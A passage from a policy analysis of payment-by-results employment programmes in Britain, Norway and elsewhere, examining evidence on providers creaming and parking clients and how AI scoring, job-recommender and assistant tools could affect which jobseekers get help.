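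Clients with health conditions were less likely to get a job, and the researchers judged that Restart was less able to help people with physical or more severe mental health conditions and those out of work for more than about two years. They also found that providers met the service standards, but clients' experiences varied. Many had regular, productive meetings, while others had no regular appointments or saw no use in them. This is roughly the pattern an auditor would expect from parking, but it would also arise if some advisers were better than others. The evaluation found that the relationship with the adviser mattered most to clients' progress.

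Restart also served highly skilled clients poorly. Clients with better qualifications were more likely to be in work at the first survey and less likely to find the scheme useful. An economist might say that providers earn little from giving these clients extra help. The evaluators' explanation was that ordinary advisers didn't know enough to help specialists. Both explanations could be true, because hiring an adviser who understands specialist careers costs money and may bring in few extra payments.

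Restart clients were more likely to be in work than the 635 people who never started, but the researchers warn that the non-starters differed from clients in ways that may explain why they did not start. Similar shares of both groups were claiming Universal Credit.

DWP's later interviews, on the scheme's extension, found that one provider sorted clients into five "pathways", ranging from people furthest from work to people ready for it, with separate ones for graduates and the self-employed. One staff member said they tended to see clients closer to work more often. Others described using AI to train clients for interviews, which is different from using it to rank them. Staff also said that providers have little choice but to leave some clients alone. These clients join while waiting for an assessment of whether they are fit for work, and if it frees them from having to look for a job, they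 usually stay on the provider's books but need not do anything.

These interviews are weaker evidence about selection than those on the Work Programme. Managers nominated the staff, DWP researchers asked the questions, and the 43 people interviewed came from four areas. Staff impressions can also mislead. Many interviewees thought Restart worked less well for people who needed English classes, yet in the 2024 evaluation clients with English as a second language were more likely than others to be in work at the first survey. Many people with English as a second language speak it well, so the two groups differ, but the contrast is a reason to check staff impressions against outcomes.

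According to the 2024 evaluation, an impact study would follow, but DWP does not appear to have published one by December 2026. *Employment Schemes* (Johnson, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, says that Restart raised participants' employment by "30% more than the comparison group". The same sentence attributes the figure to analysis of the Work Programme, and the answer gives no reference. If the figure is a relative rise, a 30% chance of work would become 39%, a gain of nine percentage points, compared with the six that DWP assumed when it planned the scheme. A buyer should not use the figure to set a price without the study behind it.

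### The Netherlands: one change of contract

The Dutch study by Koning and Heinrich found that full payment by results raised placements by 2.1 percentage points. It used difference-in-differences, which was possible because the benefit administration changed the contract for some groups of clients and not for others. Suppose placements rise from 30% to 35% in the groups with the new contract and from 20% to 23% in those with the old one. The three-point rise common to both probably reflects the economy, and the remaining two points are the estimated effect of the new contract. The same method can be applied to the characteristics of people who join or drop out, which makes this design one of the few that can detect creaming at intake.

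In *Performance Pay for Private Program Providers and Impact on Participants*, Hernæs (2025) summarises Koning and Heinrich's results as better short-term placement for the more employable clients, along with some selection of clients (creaming). These results are close to what the effort and intake conditions predict, and they are the clearest sign from a before-and-after design that stronger outcome payments change which clients providers favour.

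The benefit administration never used full payment for unemployed people with poor prospects, so a commissioner can learn little from the study about how such contracts would affect clients like Cara. Its findings also depend on the assumption that both sets of groups would have followed the same trend without the new contract, which is doubtful if vacancies for easy-to-place workers recover first after a recession.

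### Norway: a trial of payment by results

Norway's labour and welfare administration, NAV, ran the most direct test. Between April 2018 and December 2021, in five counties, a caseworker who wanted to send a client to the country's largest employment programme phoned a colleague, who entered the client's identification number on a website. The site then assigned the client at random. Of 4,898 clients, 1,825 went to a provider paid by outcome and 3,073 to one paid by the hour.

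The hourly contract assumed an average of ten hours of help per client each month. Advisers told the evaluators that most clients got ten hours whatever their needs. The outcome-paid contract left the hours to the provider and split the price into three milestones:

- 20% when the client completed an opening phase of up to two months, with an assessment and a plan.
- 40% when the client got a permanent job of at least half-time hours, or a temporary one lasting more than six months.
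- 40% when the client kept a permanent job for more than six months, or a temporary one for more than nine.

Different rules applied to people on sick leave or disability benefit. Clients had to reach every milestone within ten months of leaving the programme.

#### Effects on work

Twelve months after assignment, employment was almost the same in both groups. Hernæs reports the differences with standard errors, which measure how much an estimate would typically vary by chance if someone repeated the trial. The true difference probably lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.

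| Twelve months after assignment | Hourly pay | Difference under outcome pay | Standard error | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any earnings | 47% | −0.4 points | 1.6 | −3.6 to +2.7 |
| Job of at least half-time | 34% | +0.8 points | 1.5 | −2.1 to +3.8 |
| Full-time job | 23% | −0.9 points | 1.3 | −3.5 to +1.6 |

The published table gives the full-time figure as −0.091, a fall of nine points, which would be large and statistically significant. Hernæs describes all the effects as small and insignificant, so the correct value is probably −0.0091, which the table above uses.

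With a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, the trial cannot exclude an employment loss of three points or a gain of two, although the paper states that the results rule out effects of one point in either direction. Ruling out a one-point effect would take a standard error of about 0.5 points, and therefore a trial about ten times as large. The paper's claim that the results exclude a monthly earnings effect of €5 fails for the same reason. The earnings units are also doubtful, since the table implies average earnings of €120 a month in a group where a third of people had at least a half-time job.

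NAV paid about €467 per client per month under outcome pay, against €640 under hourly pay, which Hernæs converts into a saving of around €1,600 for the average client. If the true effect on work is zero, this saving is a clear gain. At the bad end of the range, NAV would save €160,000 per 100 clients, but 3.6 fewer of them would have earnings a year later, or about €44,000 saved for each person who would otherwise have had earnings. The saving may shrink in a later tender. Some providers told the evaluators that they had been too optimistic about placements and would have to raise their prices, and a few had bid low on purpose to enter the market.

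#### Who took part

Random assignment determines which provider clients are offered, but some clients never start. About 75% to 80% eventually took part in the programme the computer had assigned them, and the share was around five percentage points lower under outcome pay. If outcome-paid providers had discouraged unpromising clients, the shortfall would be largest among those who were hard to place.

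One group, people whom NAV had registered as having reduced work capacity, was 6.9 percentage points less likely to start under outcome pay than under hourly pay. When the model included every other characteristic, the gap was 4.8 points and just short of statistical significance. Interviewees said the reason was that someone who can manage only a few hours a week is unlikely to reach a milestone that requires half-time work.

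The 6.9-point gap probably overstates the selection. The published model has no separate term for the general shortfall, and its gaps for women and immigrants, 4.9 and 4.8 points, are close to that shortfall. If the 6.9 points also include the shortfall, the gap among people with full work capacity would be about three points, since the groups with full and reduced capacity were of similar size. The part specific to reduced capacity would then be three or four points.

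Age and work experience showed the opposite pattern. Older and more experienced people were more likely than others to start under hourly pay, but this tendency was weaker or absent under outcome pay, which isn't what one would expect if providers were trying to reject weak candidates. It is also not certain that providers caused the shortfall. Caseworkers knew which contract each client had drawn and may have pushed less hard when they thought it unsuitable. Hernæs concludes that, without a trial, caseworkers and providers might both steer stronger clients towards outcome-paid contracts.

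#### What happened inside the programme

Among clients who started the programme, those under outcome pay left slightly faster in the first six months, but after that more of them were still on it. Creaming followed by parking could have produced this pattern, and so could thorough, longer help for harder cases. The outcome-paid advisers described their work in the second way. They said they assessed clients more carefully, used less work training, placed people directly into jobs and could spend their hours where they were most useful. Hernæs does not choose between the two explanations. Records of the hours each client received in months seven to twelve could have shown which was right.

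Three of the providers on outcome pay gave their staff bonuses. One at first paid a bonus only to its manager, who gave it up because it distorted the work. Another moved from individual to collective bonuses to think "more holistically". The third shared its bonus among all staff from the start, reasoning that some advisers get clients who are ready for work and others get ones who need years of help. These firms had found for themselves the problem with paying an adviser £100 for each placement.

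### Public and private providers: France, Denmark and Germany

Several trials have compared public and private employment services. In a French experiment by Behaghel and colleagues, the private firms did worse with the most employable clients. Hernæs reports that in three Scandinavian studies, including a Danish trial by Rehwald, Rosholm and Svarer (2017), private providers worked in markedly different ways from the public service but got much the same employment results. A 2018 review by Crépon reached a similar view of the wider evidence.

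The evidence from Germany is more mixed. In a review of whether private placement services work better than public ones, Stephan (2024) stresses that outsourcing needs reasonably complete contracts and close monitoring of quality and quantity. Homrighausen (2014) compared German providers on different payment terms and found that clients stayed in work longer where outcome payments were high and for less time where the upfront payment was high. The study adjusted only for observed client characteristics, so other differences between clients or providers may explain some of the result.

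Public-private trials make it hard to study selection because they change ownership, payment terms, working methods and often caseloads all at once. If the private firms do worse, the cause may be the payment terms or just the firms' inexperience. The Norwegian design isolates the effect of payment much better. Three of its four outcome-paid firms also held hourly contracts in other areas, and NAV required any provider running both to use separate staff and premises. But NAV had to choose providers by tender and could not assign contracts at random, so the firms that won outcome-paid contracts may have been those suited to them.

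### Why interviews and trials disagree

Interviewers ask how providers treat different clients, while trials measure how many people end up in work on average, so interviews can correctly find that providers favour some clients even when trials correctly find no average effect. Suppose a provider moves hours from 1,000 clients with poor prospects to 1,000 with good ones. If the first group's chance of a job falls by three percentage points and the second's rises by three, 30 fewer people in the first group find work and 30 more in the second do. The average does not change, so a trial that reports only the average will find no effect.

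Hernæs compared subgroups to see whether the average effect hid differences between them, and found no sign that outcome pay helped people with full work capacity while harming those with reduced capacity. He also used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches for any combination of characteristics that marks out people who gained more or less, and found none. Such checks need far more people than the main comparison, however. Halving the sample raises the standard error from 1.6 points to about 2.3, and the standard error of the difference between the two halves is about 3.2. The shift in the example creates a six-point gap between the groups, which a trial of Norway's size would miss about half the time.

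Parking may also reduce employment less than its critics fear. In the earlier example, ten hours of help raised Cara's chance of a job by six percentage points. If a provider parked one client in five, all of them like Cara, and kept the savings, average employment would fall by 1.2 points, well within the Norwegian trial's margin of error. Parking half of all clients would lower it by three points, which the trial could not rule out either, but an interviewer would hear about it at once because half the clients would be getting almost no help.

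Random assignment prevents some of the selection that people worry about, because a computer picks the provider's clients. An intention-to-treat analysis also counts everyone assigned, including those who never start, so selection between assignment and the first meeting cannot inflate the provider's results. This makes the estimate of the effect on jobs trustworthy, but it also means that a trial tests outcome pay under conditions where creaming at intake is less profitable than it would be elsewhere. Any creaming in a trial should appear in the record of who started, and the Norwegian data do show a modest gap there.

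The comparison service also matters. Practitioners told Hernæs that the hourly-paid programme was already intensive and of high quality, which left little for better incentives to improve. An outcome-paid provider that kept roughly to the professional norms of such a programme would not park many people. In surveys, the two groups of Norwegian providers described similar organisation, routines and content. NAV also monitored the outcome-paid contracts, partly to check that nobody was being neglected.

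The Work Programme's contracts were harsher than Norway's, with no fixed fee in the later years, discounted prices and loose promises of minimum service. Norway paid a fifth of the price for the opening phase, and quality counted for 50% or 60% of the marks in the two tenders with detailed records. A Swedish trial compared payment terms within one programme, but no trial has tested contracts as harsh as the Work Programme's against a fixed fee. The British interviews are therefore the best available evidence on how providers behave under such terms, although they include no count of clients. The Norwegian trial suggests that milder terms need not reduce average employment much.

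## Finding out what an AI tool is built to predict

When Work Programme advisers rated clients red, amber or green, they were guessing how soon each person would start a job. Software can make that guess for a whole caseload overnight. It can also predict something quite different, such as which vacancies a client will click on, and a label like "smart matching" does not reveal which. A commissioner should therefore ask four questions about any tool a provider wants to use:

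1. Who runs it? A provider may stand to earn outcome payments from a score, but a public employment service usually does not.
2. What event does it predict, and over what period?
3. Whose records did it learn from?
4. What does a client with a high score get, and what does a client with a low score get?

### Scores for long-term unemployment and for placement

To build a score for the risk of long-term unemployment, a developer takes the records of people who lost their jobs some years ago. The records show what the employment service knew about each person on the first day, such as age, education, last job and earlier periods of unemployment, and whether the person was still unemployed a year later. A statistical model finds which of those facts went with long-term unemployment and uses them to estimate the probability for a new client. A score for the probability of placement works the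 same way, except that the developer records whether the person got a job. If both scores cover the same event and period, they add up to 100%, so Cara's 8% chance of a job is a 92% risk of not getting one.

The outcome a tool is trained to predict rarely matches its description exactly. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021), Kern, Bach and colleagues built scores from German administrative records of 643,690 spells of unemployment, and counted a spell as long-term if it lasted more than a year. A spell can end because the person found a job or because they stopped dealing with the employment service, and a model trained on this outcome treats the two alike. A provider could instead train a score on whether past clients earned enough to trigger an outcome payment. That score would predict the provider's income, though it might be marketed as a measure of "job-readiness".

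The researchers trained the German models on unemployment spells that began between 2010 and 2015, and tested them on spells from 2016. Given a random pair of spells, one longer than a year and one shorter, the best model assigned the long one the higher risk 77% of the time. Among the 10% of spells with the highest scores, 37% lasted more than a year, against 13% of all spells. Flagging that 10% would mean flagging about 8,970 of the 89,710 spells, of which some 3,360 were long, and missing another 8,150 long ones. Flagging the top quarter would catch 58% of the long spells, but only 30% of the flagged spells would be long.

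Whoever uses the score still has to decide who gets help. With the earlier example's job chances of 60%, 30% and 8%, three simple rules pick three different people:

| Rule for using the same score | Who gets help first |
|---|---|
| Lowest job chance | Cara |
| Middling job chance | Ben |
| Highest job chance | Anna |

Employment services have adopted the first two rules. A provider in a hurry to get paid has a reason to adopt the third.

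#### Flanders and the Netherlands: finding people at risk

The Flemish and Dutch public employment services both predict long-term unemployment to identify people at risk early. Many countries that use such scores appear to direct help to those with the highest risk, according to Kern and colleagues. The Flemish service, VDAB, predicts unemployment of more than six months, and its model learns partly from what people click on its website.

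Kern and colleagues also summarise a study of the Flemish model by Desiere and Struyven, which found that the model wrongly flagged migrants, disabled people and older people as high-risk more often than others. The model did not use these characteristics directly, but it used related information, such as language skills. How much harm a wrong flag does depends on the answer to the fourth question. If flagged people get extra help, someone gets help they did not need. If a provider used the same score to decide whom not to help, that person would lose the service.

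A high score can also create an obligation. US states predict which benefit claimants will use up their entitlement and require those with a high predicted risk to attend re-employment workshops.

#### Austria: help for the middle

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, tested a different rule in 2019 and planned to introduce it nationwide in 2020. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs the system from official documents. For each person, the system predicts the probability of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months and the probability of at least 180 days within two years. Anyone above 66% on the first goes into group A, anyone below 25% on the second goes into group C, and the rest form group B.

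The AMS intended to concentrate its spending on group B. People in group A would get less because they would probably find work anyway. People in group C would also get less, and the AMS would pass them to an outside institution. The AMS justified this by saying that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little to improve either group's chances of being hired.

The AMS used job chance as a stand-in for added value and assumed that added value was highest in the middle. This happens to be right for Anna, Ben and Cara, whose added values are 5, 15 and 6 points. But neither of the AMS's predictions measures added value, so the AMS could not use them to identify a person in group C who would have gained a great deal. Allhutter and colleagues warn that the mistake could also reinforce itself. People in group C get less help, so fewer of them find work, and the next version of the model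 learns from those results.

The published documents partly show what data the model used. It used gender, age, citizenship, education, health problems, occupation, work history and the state of the regional labour market, and it counted caring duties only for women. The AMS may also collect data on how employers recruit, but the model did not use them. A low score may therefore partly reflect employers' prejudices, although it appears on the client's file.

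An example model in the developer's documentation subtracts 0.14 from a woman's score before converting the score to a probability. Suppose a man has a 67% chance on the short-term prediction and goes into group A. A woman with the same record has a chance of about 64%, so she goes into group B and gets more help than he does. If the long-term model had the same penalty, it would reduce the help given to women near the threshold between groups B and C. A man with a 26% chance would be in group B, while a woman with his record, at about 23%, would be in group C and get less help.

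The AMS system has 96 models, one for each combination of two predictions, four populations and twelve points in a spell of unemployment. The developer published precision figures, from 80% to 91%, for only nine selected populations. A commissioner should ask for the figures for every group the tool will score, especially people with incomplete work records, for whom the AMS needed separate models.

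#### Germany: simulating the rules first

Kern and colleagues applied three rules to the same German scores, assuming that flagged people would get support. One rule flagged the 10% at highest risk, another flagged the top 25%, and the third, modelled on Austria's approach, flagged the middle 50%. The figures below are for their best model and show how much more or less likely each group was to be flagged.

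| Who gets flagged | Non-Germans compared with Germans | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% by risk | 6 points less likely | 3 points more likely |
| Top 25% by risk | 12 points less likely | 7 points more likely |
| Middle 50% | 23 points more likely | 3 points less likely |

Non-Germans' unemployment spells were actually only two percentage points less likely to become long-term. The model used neither gender nor nationality as an input. The gaps arose because other facts in the records differed between the groups, which left non-Germans' scores clustered in the middle. Among people with a high-school diploma, the 23-point gap shrank only to 19, so education explains little of it.

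This simulation doesn't determine which rule is fair, because that depends on who ought to get the help. But a commissioner with old records could run the same test on a provider's proposed rule before anyone uses it on a client.

### Estimates of added value

A provider that wants to know where help makes the most difference needs a third kind of score. To build it, a developer needs records of similar people who did and did not get the help, ideally chosen by lottery. Suppose 500 people like Ben get ten hours of an adviser's time and another 500 do not, and 45% of the first group find work compared with 30% of the second. The help then raises the share who find work by an estimated 15 percentage points, with a likely range of 9 to 21. The same experiment with 1,000 people like Cara gives an estimate of 6 points, with a likely range of about 2 to 10. The developer needs an experiment of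 this size for every type of client the tool distinguishes.

A placement score is the easiest tool for a provider to build because it needs only the provider's ordinary records. But those records don't separate people's chances of finding work from the effect of the help they received. If a provider has always given ten hours of help to people like Ben and none to people like Cara, its records will show 45% of people like Ben in work and 8% of people like Cara. A model trained on those records will give Cara a score of 8%, although she would have a 14% chance with ten hours of help. Her score is lower because the provider parked people like her, but it looks like a fact about Cara.

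Suppliers may say that a tool finds "who will benefit most" whether it predicts placement or estimates the value that help adds. Buyers can tell the two apart by asking which people who got help the developer compared with which people who didn't. If the developer made no such comparison, the tool predicts placement. A supplier that claims to estimate each client's added value from a few thousand records also deserves some suspicion, since even the Norwegian trial, with 4,898 clients, was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

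### Tools that recommend vacancies

A recommender is a job-matching tool that shows each client a short list of vacancies. The one with the best-documented effects ran on Sweden's largest job board, which the public employment service operates. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023), in *How can AI improve search and matching?*, describe how it worked:

- Each day it collected the previous 30 days of clicks and recorded who had looked at which vacancy.
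- From these it gave every user and every vacancy 128 numbers, chosen so that a user's numbers matched those of the vacancies they had clicked.
- It ranked the vacancies a user had not yet seen by how well their numbers matched the user's, after leaving out the most popular ones to avoid sending everyone to the same employer.
- It picked up to ten vacancies, and the website displayed the first four.

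The tool had no data on a person's age, schooling or work history. It predicted, roughly, that if two people had clicked on the same vacancies, each would like the other's remaining choices.

The researchers randomly assigned 1.9 million users to see the recommendations or not, and could follow about 245,000 of them in employment records. Among those without recommendations, 60.5% had some work after entering the trial. Recommendations raised this by 0.4 percentage points, a small but cheap gain of one extra person in work for every 250 who could see them. The researchers also compared areas with and without the tool and found no significant sign that it took jobs from other people.

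#### Who gained

The Swedish result most relevant to creaming is that recommending a vacancy raised a person's chance of working at that employer about twice as much for young, less educated or unemployed people as for others. This measures a shift towards the recommended employers, which may not mean extra employment. In a British trial, Belot, Kircher and Muller's *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, long-term unemployed people received automatic suggestions of other occupations to search for. The effects on finding a stable job were positive and also larger for people who had been out of work longer, though they were significant only among those who searched at least once.

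French results are weaker. France's public employment service runs a website, La Bonne Boîte, that predicts which firms are about to hire, whether or not they have advertised. Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (*The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, 2024) emailed about 500,000 jobseekers links to particular firms and did not email about 300,000 others. They chose the links to maximise the expected number of jobs overall, allowing for the cost of changing occupation and for firms that might get too many applications. Over four months, 19% of people found work, with no significant difference between the groups. Short-term hires rose by 0.14 percentage points from about 15%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.09). Two machine-learning tests found no significant variation in the effect between jobseekers.

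This was partly because few people acted on the emails. Recipients contacted about 7% of the firms recommended to them, and the researchers estimate they would have contacted 6% anyway. *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?*, by Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues, reports on another French trial, with 212,277 people. It found modest effects on how people searched, and Behaghel and colleagues report that it had no effect on employment. Behaghel and colleagues also cite a trial by Altmann and colleagues in which advice raised employment but displaced other jobseekers considerably once most people in a local market received it.

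None of these recommenders rationed anything. Showing Cara a list takes nothing away from Anna, whereas an adviser's hour can go to only one of them. But a recommender can still leave out people who seldom search. The Swedish tool made suggestions only to users who had clicked on at least three vacancies in the past 30 days, and the clients who are hardest to place are the least likely to qualify.

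#### What a recommender should predict

A tool can be built to predict something other than clicks. Suppose a client could apply for three jobs. She has a 20% chance of getting a cleaning job worth £50 a week more to her than staying unemployed, a 5% chance of an office job worth £150 more, and a 15% chance of a care job worth £100 more. A tool that predicts hiring puts the cleaning job first, and one that predicts what she would like puts the office job first. Her expected gain is highest from the care job, at £15 a week, compared with £10 from the cleaning job and £7.50 from the office job.

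Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, formalise this, adding the cost of applying and of rejection. In their model the value of showing someone a vacancy is:

value = p × σ × log(1 + e^(Δ/σ))

Here p is the chance that an application succeeds, Δ is how far the job's worth to the person exceeds the minimum that makes applying worthwhile, and σ measures how much tastes vary. Her probability of applying depends only on Δ and σ. She can therefore be equally likely to apply to two vacancies even though the one with a 20% chance of success is worth four times as much to her as the one with a 5% chance.

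In two randomised experiments with the French employment service, Bied and colleagues found that jobseekers responded better to recommendations based on a formula combining their preferences and hiring chances than to recommendations based on either alone. The second experiment tested a tool trained on applications and another designed to approximate the formula. Both clearly outperformed the service's existing tools on clicks and applications. The tool approximating the formula was only slightly better than the one trained on applications on the researchers' own measure of jobseekers' welfare. The experiments compared designs and were not intended to measure whether jobseekers found work.

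A provider could also rank vacancies by their chance of leading to an outcome payment. This would favour steady jobs, which many clients also want, if the contract pays after 26 weeks, but whatever the client can start soonest if it pays after four.

### Tools that rank candidates for employers

Some job-matching tools give an employer a ranked list of people. The tool compares the vacancy with each candidate's record and predicts whom the employer would want to interview or hire. Horton tested one in an online labour market and reported the results in *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations* (2017). Employers who received recommendations filled 20% more of their technical vacancies than employers who did not. The people they recruited were strong candidates and statistically indistinguishable from those whom employers recruited on their own.

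A tool that picks the best matches for each vacancy is good for an employer, but a provider that ran it on its own caseload could end up creaming without anyone deciding to. Suppose 300 clients are looking for work and the tool shortlists the five best matches for each of 40 vacancies. That makes 200 places, but if the same 50 people fill them all, the other 250 will never be shortlisted. A commissioner should therefore ask how many different clients the tool puts forward each month, as well as how many vacancies it fills.

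### Language-model assistants

Chatbots and writing assistants run on language models, which predict the next words of a text. They don't score clients, so the answer to the second question seems harmless. The other three questions still matter, because an assistant can change how advisers spend their time and what they read about a client.

Serco, a Restart provider, describes one use of AI on an undated web page, *Restart Scheme utilise AI to improve participants' CVs*. Previously, an adviser who wanted a CV for a client booked an appointment of at least an hour with a trainer or an outside organisation. Now the adviser and client talk for ten minutes and the software produces a basic CV within a minute. It can also summarise the notes of the client's first full assessment.

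If these figures are right, the software saves about 49 minutes per client, or roughly 80 hours for every 100 clients. The software doesn't determine how that time is used. A provider could use it for longer meetings with people like Cara, use it for people like Ben, or employ fewer staff. Summaries raise a different problem, since an adviser who reads "health issues, not currently looking" may not open the full notes.

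A manager can turn an AI assistant with access to case notes into a triage tool by asking it to list the 20 clients closest to work. The commissioner needs to know which records the assistant can read and which standing instructions the provider has given it, and should ask again whenever either changes.

### What providers use in Britain and Australia

British providers' public accounts mention language models and AI training but not client scores. Serco has a CV tool, and Ingeus, another Restart provider, runs a five-session course that teaches jobseekers to use AI. Ingeus has trained 1,400 people in London and Manchester since a pilot in 2025. The absence of client scores from these accounts is weak evidence that providers don't use triage tools, because a company has little reason to advertise how it ranks its clients. DWP plans its own digital jobs and careers service with job matching.

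Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which contracts out the country's employment services, bars providers by default from using AI to deliver them. Under DEWR's *Third-Party AI Assessment Framework* (2025), a provider may use AI only if the contract allows it, the government has not banned the technology, and the department has approved the particular use in writing. The rules cover tools that providers build, buy or adapt. DEWR reviews approved uses every year, and providers must report changes to what a tool does or the data it uses.

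DEWR's *Frequently Asked Questions* state that each provider must apply for approval to use an AI system, even if the department has already accredited the system, and must apply again before offering a new service that relies on an added AI feature. This matters because suppliers sell matching as part of larger packages. ReadyTech, for example, markets Australian employment-services software that combines client records, placement tracking and "AI-powered matching". Its marketing does not show which providers use the matching, or whether the matching learns from clicks, hires or paid outcomes.

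An applicant to DEWR must state the tool's purpose, identify who may be affected, test for bias and explain in plain language how the tool reaches decisions. Efficiency alone is not a sufficient reason to use the tool. These requirements would provide most of the answers to the four questions. But the framework does not require applicants to explain how a score relates to the provider's outcome payments, so an application could describe a placement score accurately without mentioning that clients with high scores are also the ones who generate those payments. The framework also does not list the uses DEWR has approved.

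None of these trials, official documents or company statements measures how an AI tool changes which clients an outcome-paid provider helps. The recommender trials come closest, but public employment services ran those tools and earned nothing extra when an easy client found a job.

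## Judging whether an AI tool would make selection worse

Without a direct measurement of what a tool does to a provider's choice of clients, a commissioner has to break the question into parts and look for evidence on each. The claim that a tool would make creaming and parking worse needs five things to be true:

- Clients in one price group differ in how much they are worth to the provider.
- Software can tell those clients apart better than advisers can.
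- The provider can act on the scores cheaply.
- The commissioner cannot see it doing so.
- The provider earns more as a result.

### One hundred clients at one price

Suppose a price group contains 100 clients, the contract pays £5,000 for each job outcome, and help costs £400 a client. Help raises the chance of a job by 12 percentage points for 50 clients, who resemble Ben, and by 4 points for the other 50, who resemble Cara.

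A provider that cannot tell the Bens from the Caras can only help everyone or nobody. Helping everyone costs £40,000 and gets six Bens and two Caras into jobs they would not otherwise have found. The provider is paid £40,000 for those eight jobs, so it breaks even. If it has a reputation to protect or a contract to renew, it will probably help everyone.

If the provider then gets a tool that identifies the Bens, it can help only them. This costs £20,000, causes six jobs and brings in £30,000, a profit of £10,000. The provider parks the Caras, and two people who would have found work with help do not. This can happen without anyone disliking the Caras, because a manager can see that helping one of them costs £400 and brings in £200.

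A commissioner might reasonably think £10,000 in help too much for each of the two lost jobs, but it would then want the money spent on other clients. Spending the same £20,000 on another 50 clients like Ben, if the provider had them, would yield six more jobs. Under this contract, the commissioner instead saves half of the £20,000 in outcome payments it no longer owes, and the provider keeps the rest.

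### Differences within a price group

Carter and Whitworth's survey analysis found that clients in the same Work Programme price group had very different chances of finding a job. Those groups depended mainly on age and benefit type, so a commissioner might hope to do better with a statistical score. Sweden's public employment service tried this, using an official score to sort clients of its job-search programme into three bands and paying providers more for the bands with lower job chances.

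*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) describes the data behind that score. The agency had few reliable facts about individuals, so the model relied heavily on postcode statistics and was poor at distinguishing between people who lived in the same area. It classified 68% of people correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. When staff checked a set of case files by hand, 20% to 25% contained a note of a job or course that was missing from the registers. A provider that meets its clients can easily learn things about them that such a score leaves out.

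We can therefore safely assume that clients in the same price group have different chances of finding a job. Less is known about added value, which determines where a provider's effort earns it more. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (Zezulka and Genin, 2023) reports that evaluations find large differences in effect between programmes and between kinds of people. It also cites studies from Switzerland, Belgium and Germany in which employment services matched people to programmes no better than chance, which suggests that the services could not identify these differences.

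### Software against advisers

#### Swedish caseworkers and the official score

Caseworkers at the Swedish agency decide whether a newly unemployed person searches for work alone or joins a programme. They see a recommendation based on the official score and can usually overrule it. Clients book a time for a remote meeting and get whichever caseworker is free, so each caseworker meets a near-random mix of people.

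Rambjer studied 130,705 of these decisions, made by 892 caseworkers in 2022. If a caseworker sends the neediest people to programmes, many of those left to search alone should find work. Rambjer compared the employment rate among the people each caseworker left to search alone with the estimated rate if the caseworker had left the same share alone but used the score to choose them. Nobody knows how people who joined a programme would have done without it, so Rambjer estimated this from the results of caseworkers who left almost everyone to search alone, which come close to showing what happens without help.

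Caseworkers lowered this measure of alignment with need by 1.3 percentage points, or 2.2%, when they departed from the score. Only 20% of them did better than the score, though about 71% did better than a random choice. The average caseworker was half a point below random choice according to the paper's text, but half a point above it according to the paper's table. The table's figure fits the other results.

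The 1.3-point gap looks small because it is spread over the 87% of people who searched alone. Among the 13% whom caseworkers chose for programmes, the same gap comes to about nine points. The average chance of finding a job was about 56%. It was roughly 52% for the people caseworkers picked and roughly 43% for those the score would have picked, so caseworkers were helping people who were only slightly harder to place than average.

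Bad prediction seems to be only part of the explanation. In 502 cases, caseworkers overruled a recommendation for job-search help because they thought the person's prospects were good, and these people's employment rate was 6.8 percentage points above the random benchmark. Rambjer suggests that caseworkers may have been trying to give help to the people who would benefit most. If so, they failed, since the share of people in full-time work after six months was 1.4 percentage points lower for the average caseworker than for one who always followed the recommendations. After a year the gap was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

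These caseworkers were public employees who earned nothing from a placement. They also saw the recommendation before deciding, so the study measures what happens when they overrule a score, not how well they sort people unaided. A provider's adviser who talks to a client every fortnight may judge that client better than a caseworker who has had one remote meeting.

#### Asking the client

Software had a smaller advantage in Germany. *Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) compared three forecasts for 1,158 newly unemployed people, of whom 53% found work within six months. A machine-learning model was correct for 64.7% of them, the clients themselves for 63.0%, and caseworkers for 59.7%. The sample was too small to rule out chance as the reason for these gaps. The best rule predicted a job only when both the model and the client did, and was correct for 66.2%.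 The caseworker's forecast did not affect this rule's predictions.

A provider could get much of the benefit of an AI tool by asking clients one question about their job prospects. *Biases-Informed Job Search Guidance* (2026), a study of French jobseekers, found that people's own expectations predict whether they find work, and proposes using them to tailor help at low cost.

Machine learning has a larger advantage over simpler statistical models for some purposes. In Australian simulations, *Using Machine Learning to Create an Early Warning System for Welfare Recipients* (2020) found that it explained at least 14 percentage points more of the variation in how long people stay on benefits. But Kuikka, in *The (Un)Predictability of Early (Un)Employment*, found that models using Finnish population registers were accurate because they predicted correctly for people in work, and that they got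 most of the unemployed wrong. A provider could not rely on such a model to identify the clients who will not find work.

More powerful software does not remove this limit if the records lack the relevant facts. The most predictive reason Rambjer found for overruling a recommendation was that the client already had some work or a job about to start, which a caseworker learns in conversation. A language model might also find this in advisers' notes, which would be a bigger change than a better statistical method.

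#### What a small advantage is worth

This example uses the German percentages, although they measure predictions of jobs, not of added value. An adviser who puts 60% of clients in the correct half would help 30 Bens and 20 Caras, which would cause 4.4 jobs and earn a profit of £2,000. Software that puts 65% in the correct half would cause 4.6 jobs and earn £3,000.

Where advisers already sort clients into red, amber and green, slightly better software does not reduce the number of jobs and may save a few. Jobs are lost when a provider that used to help everyone starts to sort. The number of jobs falls from eight to 4.6, for a profit of £3,000. For such a provider, an inaccurate tool leads to fewer jobs than an accurate one and earns less.

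### Predicting job chance is not predicting added value

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses two cases to explain when a prediction is enough for a decision. A weather forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because everyone knows what an umbrella does in the rain. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how much the drug would help the patient, which a forecast of how ill the patient will become does not show. Help for unemployed people is like the drug, because a forecast of who will find work does not show how much the help would improve their chances.

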